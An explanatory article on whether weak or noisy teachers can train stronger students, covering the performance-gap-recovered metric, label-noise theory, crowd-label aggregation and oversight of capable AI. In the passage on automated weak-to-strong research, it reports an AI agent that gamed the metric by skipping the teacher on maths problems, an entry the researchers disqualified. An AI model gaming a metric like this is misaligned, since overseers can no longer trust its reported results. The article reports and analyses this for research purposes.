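# Can a weaker teacher train a stronger student? Learning from imperfect and crowd-sourced guidance

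## What the question means and how success is measured

Machine-learning models usually learn from answers supplied to them, and many of those answers are wrong. Crowd workers misread instructions, hand-written rules miss exceptions, and small models make errors that larger ones would avoid. Researchers studying weak teachers ask whether a model can become more accurate than the flawed source it learned from, and under what conditions. Some combine many unreliable sources and estimate how reliable each one is; data programming, for instance, merges the votes of many small labelling rules. Others train a capable model on the output of a less capable one, an approach Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

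### Teachers, students and labels

A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "spam" for an email or "positive" for a film review. During training, the model predicts a label for each example, and the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. A clean label is one whose correctness is not in doubt, while a weak label comes from a fallible source. The program treats both as correct because it doesn't check whether labels are right.

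Developers typically train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which requires no human labels and gives the model broad abilities. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples from one task. In weak-to-strong work, researchers use the weak labels only during fine-tuning, when the model has already learned a great deal from pretraining.

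The teacher is the source of the guidance, and the student is the model in training. The student's ceiling is the performance it reaches when it trains on clean labels instead of the teacher's labels.

Guidance takes several forms. A label may be a single answer or a set of probabilities over the possible answers. An explanation describes in words how to decide ("emails that ask for a bank password are usually spam"). A worked solution gives the steps as well as the answer. A comparison states which of two responses is better, and a score rates a single response. Teachers also vary. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) lists models of different sizes, heuristic rules, language models that act as judges, and human experts.

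The question matters for two separate reasons. First, expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so anyone who builds an ordinary classifier would like to get by with cheap ones. Second, people need a way to supervise AI systems that outperform them. Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's responses and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works when the raters can tell good responses from bad ones, but Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human rater could check whether that code is safe or follows the user's instructions. In their experiments, a small model stands in for the human and a large model for the system the human can no longer evaluate.

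### Two senses of "weaker"

A teacher can be weaker because it makes more mistakes on the task or because it is a less capable model in general, and a teacher that is weaker in one sense is often not weaker in the other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports averages over 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Before any training on the task, the students answered 75.1% of the questions correctly. The teachers, already fine-tuned on the task, scored 79.2%, so the "weak" models were initially more accurate. Fine-tuning raised the students' accuracy to 82.5% with the teachers' labels and 86.3% with clean labels.

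A teacher is therefore weak if it makes more mistakes on the task than the student could make after training on correct answers, whatever the student's score before training. This definition also covers human teachers. A crowd worker is far more capable in general than a program that sorts film reviews, but a tired worker on the four-hundredth review may well make more errors than the program would after good training.

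### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure of success compares three models. The experimenter fine-tunes a small model on clean labels to make the teacher, fine-tunes a large model on the teacher's labels to make the student, and fine-tunes another copy of the large model on clean labels to find the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes these steps as the pipeline that later work took over from Burns and colleagues. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

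PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that equals its teacher gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative number. The ratio can also use errors instead of scores, as in *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025). The errors in this example are 40%, 30% and 20%, which also give a PGR of 0.5.

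How closely the student copies its teacher is a poor measure of success. If the student agreed with the teacher on every test question, its accuracy would equal the teacher's and the PGR would be 0. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows mathematically that when the teacher misses part of the true pattern, a student can have a small imitation error and a large true error. An experimenter who monitored only the imitation error would wrongly conclude that the training had succeeded.

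PGR's worst weakness is that it becomes unreliable when its denominator, the gap between teacher and ceiling, is small. An error of one point in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, and by 1.0 when the gap is one point. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports a one-point gap for one pair of models on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, with the teacher at 11.6% and the ceiling at 12.6%. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, according to *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), so that gap is about 13 problems. On a test of this size, a score near 12% has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, which is almost as large as the gap, so the resulting PGR is mostly noise.

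For the same pair, on a test of moral judgement, the teacher scored 89.4% and the ceiling only 86.5%. The denominator is then negative, so lower student accuracy gives a higher PGR. A student at 88%, worse than its teacher, would get a PGR of about 0.48. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* rightly treats PGR as invalid in such cases and leaves the entry blank. The teacher, Mistral-7B, and the student, Llama3-8B, are close in size, and the teacher was not the weaker model on this test.

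*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses the same ratio, but its floor and ceiling are a model's scores under two kinds of prompt. The resulting values are noisy and occasionally enormous, so the paper averages the scores over many datasets and models before taking a single ratio. If it averaged separate ratios instead, one with a tiny denominator could dominate the result.

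The measure also depends on how accurately the experimenter estimates the ceiling. If careless training leaves the clean-label model at 80% when it could have reached 90%, the student at 70% appears to have recovered half the gap when it has recovered a third. Even with careful training, the right ceiling is debatable. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the students recovered about 46% of the gap to the clean-label model. But the small teachers correctly answered some questions that the clean-label model got wrong, and an ideal student would have learned those answers too. The paper puts the ceiling for such a student at 89.2%, and measured against that, the same students recovered 33% of the gap.

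Papers choose different floors too. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* uses the score of a small chat model as released as the "weak" score, while other work uses the score of a small model fine-tuned on the task. In the worked example, a floor of 50% instead of 60% would raise the PGR from 0.5 to 0.67. This makes PGR figures from different papers hard to compare. Even within one paper they may be uninformative. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found no meaningful pattern in how PGR varied from one weak model to another.

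Finally, a high PGR does not show how the student achieved it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods that raise PGR. To allow for the measure's weaknesses, the researchers chose two models for which the gap was large and the teacher was better than chance. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 by hand, and the agents reached 0.97. On maths problems, however, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and skipped the teacher, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. When they tried one of the best legitimate methods on a production-scale model, they found no statistically significant gain. A PGR near 1 for one pair of models on one test therefore needs to be repeated elsewhere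 before anyone relies on it.

### Three tests that can disagree

With several teachers, "better than the teacher" becomes ambiguous. It could mean that the student beats the teachers' combined answer, beats the best single teacher, or reaches the best performance it is capable of. Li and Cai prove that none of these implies another for students that fit a linear model to fixed features, with performance measured by squared error.

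When the student trains on clean labels, its remaining error is A, which is nonzero if the student is too simple to represent the truth exactly. The combined teachers have error I + F, where I is the part the student can represent and so inherits, and F is the part it cannot represent and so filters out. The student trained by these teachers has error A + I, so it beats them when F is larger than A. It reaches its ceiling, an error of A, only when I is zero. It beats the best single teacher when A + I is smaller than that teacher's error, which A, I and F do not determine.

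The cases below are invented, with A = 3 throughout. Lower is better.

| Situation | Combined teachers | Best single teacher | Ceiling | Student | The only test it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad teachers get too much weight (I = 2, F = 5) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Beats the combined teachers |
| Teachers' mistakes largely cancel (I = 1, F = 1) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | Beats the best single teacher |
| Student is too simple for the task (I = 0, F = 2) | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | Reaches its ceiling |

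A single PGR figure can hide whether the student outperforms its best teacher. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) computes a PGR against each teacher and reports the average. If a student scores 70%, the ceiling is 80%, and two teachers score 50% and 72%, the separate PGRs are 0.67 and −0.25. Their average is 0.21, even though the student scores lower than the better teacher.

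All three tests leave out a more practical comparison. Training the teacher usually required clean labels, which could have been used to train the strong model directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* compares the two options with the outperforming ratio, which is the strong model's error after fine-tuning on the few clean labels available, divided by its error after fine-tuning on weak ones. A ratio below 1 means that the strong model did better with the clean labels. This is probably the first number to check for someone who wants cheap labels. It matters less for supervising very capable systems, because clean labels may not exist for their tasks. Without clean labels, no one could measure a ceiling or compute a PGR either, so PGR only works for tasks whose answers people already have.

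### Eliciting and teaching

Guidance may improve a student by bringing out an ability it already gained in pretraining, usually called eliciting, or by supplying something new, called teaching. Weak-to-strong generalisation is meant to work by eliciting. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should already have some representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so the weak teacher only has to draw this out.

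Test scores alone cannot show whether training drew out an ability the student already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and an absent one can produce the same score before fine-tuning, and that accuracy rises with more data in either case. This weakens the common inference from a low score to a hidden ability. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, for example, reports that a 70-billion-parameter model scored notably badly on reasoning problems before fine-tuning, and interprets this as a sign of unrealised capability. A real lack of ability would explain the low score equally well.

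The amount of information the student has to take from the labels may differ. If a pretrained model already contains a few candidate rules, one example can be enough to pick among them. For example, a model asked for "2 + 2" might reply "4", "2 × 2", or that this is a simple addition problem. A single labelled example shows which kind of reply is wanted and doesn't have to teach the model arithmetic.

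Donoway and colleagues measure this with the excess description length. For each training label, they record the model's loss just before it trains on that label, subtract the final model's average loss on test data, and add up the differences. With the loss in bits, a fifty-fifty guess between two answers has a loss of 1 bit. Imagine two students that each see 1,000 labels, start at 1 bit and finish at 0.2. One drops to 0.2 after five labels, for a total of 5 × 0.8 = 4 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000 labels, for a total of about 400 bits. Both start and finish with the same loss, but the first looks like eliciting and the second like teaching. On purely random labels, the expected total is zero because there is nothing to learn that carries over to the test data. The measure depends on the training procedure, and part of an early gain may reflect only learning the answer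 format. The paper presents its worked cases as conceptual illustrations and leaves the empirical check to a companion paper.

Both processes seem to occur with weak teachers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* sorts the test questions by which models got them right. The weakly trained student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the teacher got wrong and the clean-label model got right, and it can hardly have learned those answers from the teacher. The student also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and the clean-label model got wrong, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed on by the teacher. That figure probably overstates the teacher's contribution, because even two models trained on the same clean labels would not miss exactly the same questions.

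If training mainly draws out what the student already knows, the teacher may be unnecessary. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) treats training with no teacher as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation, and claims results that match or exceed human supervision on a range of tasks. Whether the student already knows the task also affects how many mistakes it can tolerate. If it already has the right rule for a yes-or-no task, and the teacher errs at random on 30% of the labels, the right rule will agree with about 140 of 200 labels and an unrelated rule with about 100, which is enough to tell them apart. A student that has to learn the rule from scratch needs many more labels to average out the errors. If the errors follow a pattern, the rule that best fits the labels will reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

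## Learning from one teacher who makes random mistakes

A student can outperform its only teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random, because random mistakes contain no pattern to learn. Suppose a teacher labels pictures of handwritten digits and, for a random half of them, picks one of the nine wrong digits at random. Among pictures that look like a 7, about 50% of the labels are "7", and each other digit gets about 5.6% (50% divided by nine). The student can't tell which labels are wrong, so its best strategy is to predict the most common label for similar pictures. It then labels nearly all the 7s correctly, although the teacher got only half of them right.

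The true digit remains the most common label until the teacher is wrong 90% of the time, at which point all ten labels are equally common. The student can learn from one label per picture because it averages over different pictures that look alike, so it has to see many of them.

### Two classes and the cost in examples

With two classes, every wrong label falls on the same alternative, so the teacher must be right more than half the time. Let η be the flip rate, the probability that the teacher gives the wrong one of the two labels, and let R be the true error rate of some rule the student might adopt. The rule disagrees with a label when the label is right and the rule is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or when the label is wrong and the rule is right, which has probability η(1 − R). Adding these gives

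disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)R.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents this result, which goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988). As long as the noise rate η is below 1/2, a rule with more true errors also disagrees with more of the noisy labels. The best rule on clean labels is therefore still the best on noisy ones, even if no rule available to the student is perfect.

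The noise makes good and bad rules harder to tell apart. At η = 0.3, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and a rule with 10% true errors disagrees with 34%, so the 10-point gap between them shrinks to 4 points. In general, noise multiplies the gap by (1 − 2η). Because chance variation falls with the square root of the sample size, detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, which is 6.25 times at η = 0.3, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45.

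Diochnos also proves a guarantee for a student that chooses among N rules, one of which is correct. To get a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to pick the rule with the fewest disagreements on

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. For 1,000 rules, a target error of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 2,100 examples when η is close to zero and about 13,200 when η is 0.3. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and tighter bounds exist. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) sets a tighter bound beside the one for clean labels, and the ratio between them is again 1/(1 − 2η)². Asking many workers about each example and taking the majority answer doesn't avoid the cost. By the same paper's calculation, it takes slightly more labels in total.

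We can also use the equation to estimate the teacher's error rate, η, without any clean labels. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the teacher's labels, so if it is among the candidates, the lowest disagreement rate on a large sample is an estimate of η. Estimating the reliability of several labellers at once requires other methods, which compare the labellers with each other.

### Uniform, class-dependent and example-dependent noise

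Researchers call wrong labels "label noise" and distinguish three kinds by what the chance of an error depends on. Under uniform noise, every example has the same chance of a wrong label, and every wrong class is equally likely. Under class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the true class, as when a teacher misses spam more often than it marks genuine email as spam. Under example-dependent noise, the chance depends on the example's content.

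Under class-dependent noise, a perfect rule still agrees with the teacher's labels most often, but a worse imperfect rule can agree with them more often than a better one. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and the teacher mislabels 40% of the spam and 5% of the genuine email. Rule A misses 10% of the spam and makes no other errors, so its true error rate is 5%. Rule B catches all the spam but flags 4% of the genuine email, so its true error rate is 2%. A perfect rule would disagree with 22.5% of the teacher's labels, Rule A with 23.5%, and Rule B with 24.3%. A student that minimizes disagreement with the labels will choose the perfect rule if it can learn it, but a student limited to A and B will choose A, even though B makes fewer true errors.

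The averaging argument can fail completely when noise depends on the example. Suppose 500 of 1,000 emails are spam, and the teacher labels every email correctly except the 100 spam emails that mention an invoice. The teacher is 90% accurate. The true rule agrees with 900 of the labels, but the rule "spam, unless it mentions an invoice" agrees with all 1,000. A student trained to match the labels will tend to learn the second rule, and more data from the same teacher won't correct this. If the 100 mistakes were random instead, the true rule would still agree with 900 labels, but no simple rule would agree with more. With enough data, a teacher that is wrong at random 40% of the time is therefore more useful than one that always mislabels spam mentioning an invoice.

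Noise that varies between examples is not always this harmful. Diochnos describes Massart noise, in which each example has its own flip rate but every rate is below 1/2, so the correct label is always the more likely one. For instance, human experts may find some cases harder than others but still be right more often than not on each. The invoice teacher fails because it mislabels every email in a group that the student can recognise.

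An adversary who can change the examples as well as their labels does far more damage. Diochnos gives a proof by Kearns and Li that no student can guarantee an error below ε if the adversary controls ε/(1 + ε) of the training data, or about 4.8% when ε is 5%. In that case, the proof uses two rules that differ only on one rare kind of example, which makes up 5% of the clean data. The adversary adds copies of it with the wrong label until both labels are equally common. The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so collecting more doesn't help the student.

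### Early experiments on images

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested the averaging argument on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 images after changing each label to a random wrong digit with a fixed probability. They changed the labels only once, before training, so the network could not average out an error by seeing the same image with different labels. With correct labels, the network misclassified 1.01% of the test images. With half the labels wrong, it misclassified 2.29%, and with 80% wrong, 8.23%. The student closed about 97% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling (the PGR) when the teacher was 50% accurate, and about 91% when the teacher was 20% accurate. Its error rose catastrophically only when the teacher was even less accurate.

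They also estimated how many noisy labels are worth one clean label, using mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the true digit. A clean label carries 2.3 units, and a label that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.044, about a fiftieth as much. By this estimate, 60,000 of these noisy labels are worth 1,148 clean ones, and in practice, training on about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results. By the same formula, about 4.5 noisy labels are worth one clean label when half of the noisy labels are wrong.

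Real labellers' mistakes are probably only partly random. Guan and colleagues also used 126,522 photographs of the retina, which 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded on a five-point scale for eye disease caused by diabetes. Two doctors gave the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Part of the error therefore seems to be random, since a doctor with fixed habits would repeat the same mistakes. Doctors agreed with each other less often than with themselves, probably because of lasting differences between them, which a student taught by only one doctor could not average away.

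A network trained on the doctors' average opinion had an error of 23.83% on 3,547 test images. Three retina specialists had settled the grades for these images by discussion. The researchers then gave the network a separate output for each doctor who had graded at least 1,000 images and one shared output for the rest. Averaging these outputs cut the error to 21.86%, and learning how much weight to give each one cut it to 20.58%. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not reduce the error further. These results support keeping track of who gave which label, but they don't show that the student outperformed its teachers, because they compare networks only with each other.

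Corrupting a fixed dataset both adds wrong labels and removes correct ones. To separate these effects, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept the correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. On MNIST, their best network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one, when only about 11% of all labels were correct, compared with 10% by chance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On the larger ImageNet collection, with five random labels per clean one, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions 70% of the time.

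Each image appeared many times with various labels, so the network might have been averaging over the repeats. The researchers checked this on a subset of MNIST by attaching the random labels to new images instead of repeated ones, and the results were essentially the same. They also tried class-dependent noise, in which some wrong classes were more common than others, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong class was nearly as frequent as the right one.

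The network needed more data when the labels were noisier. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The total number of examples therefore rose from about 22,000 to about 510,000, a factor of 23. The true class's lead over each wrong class fell from 1/11 of the labels to 1/51, a factor of about 4.6. Squaring that factor, as in the two-class calculation, predicts that the network would need about 21.5 times as many examples.

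The researchers attribute this result to how training updates a network. The program processes examples in batches and averages the parameter changes computed from each example. Changes from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches improved accuracy under noise, as expected if this explanation is right. However, for the same number of examples, clean labels always gave better results than noisy ones.

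### Memorisation and early stopping

A large network can also memorize individual wrong labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the labels in image datasets with random ones (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016). Standard networks still fitted the training data easily, but their accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

Memorisation undermines the guarantee for a student choosing among N rules. In a two-class task, a network that can reproduce any set of labels on m examples has at least 2^m rules to choose from, so the number of examples the formula requires grows faster than the number available. At a flip rate of 0.3, the true rule disagrees with 30% of the training labels, so simply minimising the loss favours a network that has memorised them all.

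The order in which the student learns often protects it from the teacher's mistakes. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) recounts a 2017 finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks often pick up simpler structure before they fit noise. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) describes two phases. At first the network moves towards the true labels, because the correctly labelled examples push it in a common direction. Once it fits those examples, their loss is small and they contribute less to the updates. The wrongly labelled examples then dominate, and the network starts to memorise them.

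Early stopping ends training before the second phase has done much damage. The experimenter sets some examples aside, tests the network on them at intervals and keeps the version that scores best. Under uniform noise, the labels on these examples can be noisy too. At η = 0.3, a version with 95% true accuracy matches 68% of the noisy labels and one with 85% matches 64%, so the more accurate version still scores higher. If the teacher's errors follow a pattern, versions that have learned the pattern score higher on noisy labels, so the experimenter needs clean ones.

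*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2020) proposed an alternative to stopping training early. The method keeps a running average of the network's past predictions and adds a term to the loss that holds new predictions close to that average. Without this term, the average itself drifted towards the wrong labels.

Memorising wrong labels does not always destroy what a network has learned. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) trained image networks on entirely random labels, using altered copies of each image (data augmentation). Only the last layers fitted the labels, and the earlier ones still learned useful features. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on four-digit addition with some wrong answers. The models still computed the intermediate steps of the sum when they gave a memorised wrong answer.

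### Label noise in fine-tuned language models

Pretrained students should tolerate random errors better because they have less to learn from the labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three older language models on several tasks, including classifying reviews as positive or negative, with a share of the training labels flipped at random. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels, in per cent.

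| | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels that are correct | 100 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

The students were more accurate than their labels in eight of the nine noisy settings, often by a wide margin. With 40% of labels flipped, the PGR was about 0.74 for Llama-2, 0.50 for GPT-2 and slightly negative for Qwen2. This much flipping doesn't change the best rule, so Qwen2 either had too few examples or memorised too many of them, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which. Small differences in the table mean little, since Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none, and accuracies were checked with repeat runs only for Llama-2 at 40%.

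English-to-French translation declined less in the two newer models. For this task, the researchers replaced correct translations with unrelated sentences, so the wrong answers had almost nothing in common. With 40% replaced, Llama-2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4, and Qwen2's fell from 44.8 to 42.7. GPT-2, which could barely translate to begin with, fell from 5.1 to 1.8.

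Random label flips probably harm a student less than a real teacher's errors do. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 result by Zhu and colleagues that BERT, an earlier language model, withstood artificial noise but lost much of its accuracy under realistic noise, where the errors depend on the example. In *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained models on labels from sources such as hand-written rules, which assign a label whenever a text matches a pattern. On news topics, the rules' majority vote was 63.8% accurate, the student reached 85.7% and the ceiling was 92.6%, a PGR of 0.76. On TREC, which sorts questions into six types, the same figures were 60.8%, 66.8% and 96.7%, a PGR of 0.17.

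The student's errors on TREC suggest that it learned a pattern in the wrong labels, whose number alone cannot explain the result. If 39% of the 4,965 training labels had been wrong at random, the mutual-information formula implies that they would have been as informative as roughly 1,360 clean ones, and the student should have scored well above 66.8%. On test questions that the rules got wrong, the student gave the same wrong answer as the rules much more often than a model trained on clean labels did. The researchers had already used early stopping, with clean labels to decide when to stop. This limits memorisation of isolated mistakes, but a student can learn a simple, consistent mistake as early as it learns the task.

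## Combining many unreliable labellers without an answer key

A student with a single teacher cannot detect the teacher's consistent mistakes, because nothing in the labels contradicts them. When several teachers label the same examples, they sometimes disagree, and each disagreement means at least one of them is wrong. By comparing their labels, a program can correct some of the mistakes and estimate how often each teacher is right, without any labels known to be correct.

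### Majority vote

The simplest method is to take the most common answer for each example. Suppose five people label emails as spam or genuine, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are. The probability is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309 that exactly three are right, 0.360 that exactly four are, and 0.168 that all five are, so the majority is right about 83.7% of the time.

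Majority vote can do worse than the best single voter when the voters differ in ability. If three independent voters are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.336 and exactly two with probability 0.452. The majority is therefore right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best voter alone.

If we knew each voter's accuracy p and the voters were independent, the best weight for each vote would be ln(p/(1 − p)). *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) gives this formula for crowd workers. The three voters here get weights of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. A voter who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so a "spam" vote from that person counts as evidence that the email is genuine.

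The two weaker voters together have less weight than the best one, so the weighted vote follows the best voter. Weighting helps more when there are more voters. With two extra voters at 60% accuracy, majority vote drops to 78.3%, while the weighted vote reaches 81.5%. The weighted vote now overrules the best voter only when all four others disagree with him.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

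Nobody knows the accuracies in advance, but we can work them out from the pattern of agreement between voters. We write each vote and each true answer as +1 for spam and −1 for genuine. A vote multiplied by the true answer is then +1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product for voter i, written a_i, equals 2p − 1, where p is that voter's accuracy. The voters with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% have a = 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

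Calculating a_i directly requires the true answers, but anyone can multiply two people's votes without them. Because the truth squared is always 1, the product of two votes equals (first vote × truth) × (second vote × truth). The average of this product is a_i·a_j under two assumptions. The first is conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one voter's mistakes don't help predict another's. The second is that each voter is equally accurate on spam and on genuine email. The average can be measured by counting how often the two voters agree.

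In the example, the best two voters agree on 62% of emails and disagree on 38%, so their average product is 0.24. The other two pairs give 0.12 and 0.08. For the best voter,

a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃)/(a₂a₃) = 0.24 × 0.12/0.08 = 0.36,

so a₁ is 0.6 and the accuracy is 80%. Dividing 0.24 and 0.12 by 0.6 gives 0.4 and 0.2 for the other two.

The square root could also be −0.6. Three voters with a = −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, all usually wrong, would agree with each other exactly as often. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the votes alone, so the method must also assume that most sources are better than chance. If most sources share a misconception, the method will rate them highly and treat the few correct ones as unreliable.

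*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this calculation in a system called FlyingSquid. It solves the equations for many groups of three sources and takes the mean or median of the answers. Because it needs only averages and square roots, it found the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier methods, which search for them step by step.

The estimates need a lot of data when the voters are weak. With 1,000 emails, the standard error of the best voter's estimated accuracy is about 6 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 2. The calculation divides by 0.08, the average product of the two weaker voters' votes, so a small error in that number changes the result considerably.

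### Dawid and Skene's method

A single accuracy figure for each voter doesn't show class-dependent noise, where a voter's error rate varies with the true class. The earliest well-known method that allows for it comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, set out to estimate how often individual observers made errors in patient records when the true response was unknown.

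Their model gives each observer a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that the observer gives each possible answer for each true answer. Consider a worker who misses 40% of spam but mislabels only 5% of genuine email. She is 12 times as likely to answer "spam" when an email is spam as when it is genuine (0.60 against 0.05). She is only about 2.4 times as likely to answer "genuine" when an email is genuine as when it is spam (0.95 against 0.40). Her "spam" votes should therefore count for much more than her "genuine" votes. The model still assumes conditional independence, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls its key assumption.

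Estimating the matrices would be easy if we knew the answers, and estimating the answers would be easy if we knew the matrices. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, alternates between the two:

1. Guess the answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate each worker's confusion matrix and how common each class is.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability of each possible answer for every example.
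4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose the program currently estimates that three workers are 80%, 70% and 60% accurate on both classes, and that half of all emails are spam. The best worker labels an email spam and the other two label it genuine. These votes have probability 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096 if the email is spam and 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084 if it is genuine, so the probability of spam is 53%. When the program next updates the confusion matrices, it counts this email as 0.53 of a spam email and 0.47 of a genuine one.

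EM can settle on estimates that no small change would improve, even when a quite different set would fit the votes better, although Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure" in their abstract. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) reduces this risk by calculating the starting estimates from the statistics of the votes, and reports better results than with random starting values.

The method is most useful when many workers aren't trying. If 60% of the crowd always click "genuine", majority vote labels every email genuine, however many people answer. Dawid and Skene's model can detect that those workers give the same answer whatever the email contains, and their votes then have no effect. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that, in a constructed case where most workers' answers are unrelated to the true labels, the method still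 converges to the right labels while majority vote does not.

### Crowd workers compared with experts

Snow and colleagues tested how many cheap labels it takes to replace an expert. They collected ten labels per item through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, on five language tasks that experts had already labelled. In one task, workers scored each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall, producing 7,000 scores for a total of two dollars.

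An expert's emotion scores had an average correlation of 0.60 with those of the other experts, where 1 means perfect agreement. One non-expert did worse, but averaging the scores of four non-experts raised the correlation to 0.61, and averaging ten raised it to 0.69. Matching an expert took two non-experts for anger and nine for surprise, while ten were not enough for fear.

Majority vote also worked well on the tasks with fixed answers. Ten workers together were 89.7% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, a little below the 91% to 96% agreement between experts. When workers chose which meaning of "president" a passage used, their majority vote differed from the expert label in one of 177 cases. In that case they voted nine to one against the expert label, which turned out to be wrong.

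The workers differed a lot in accuracy, and a few of them did much of the work, so Snow and colleagues weighted the votes with each worker's confusion matrix. Compared with majority vote, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on a task about the order of events. However, they estimated the matrices from examples with expert labels. The gain therefore shows that knowing each worker's reliability helps, but not that EM would have estimated that reliability correctly without an answer key.

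They also trained a simple emotion classifier on the 100 headlines. When trained on ten non-experts' labels, its predictions on other headlines had a correlation of 0.19 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.12 when trained on one expert's labels. Even one non-expert label per headline gave 0.14. The researchers suggest that the non-expert labels worked better because each set came from several people, so no single person's habits dominated. That may be right, but all three correlations are low, and far below the 0.69 that the ten non-experts' combined labels achieved.

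### Data programming

Crowd workers still have to be paid for every label. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) proposed that experts write short programs, called labelling functions, to do the labelling. Each function takes an example and either votes for a label or abstains. One might vote "spam" if an email asks for a bank password and abstain otherwise. A labelling function can also look something up in a database, pass on a crowd worker's answer or, in later work, apply a written explanation.

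Abstaining lets an expert use a rule that is reliable but narrow. An email that asks for a password is probably spam, but one that doesn't may or may not be. If the rule had to label every email, it would be wrong far more often.

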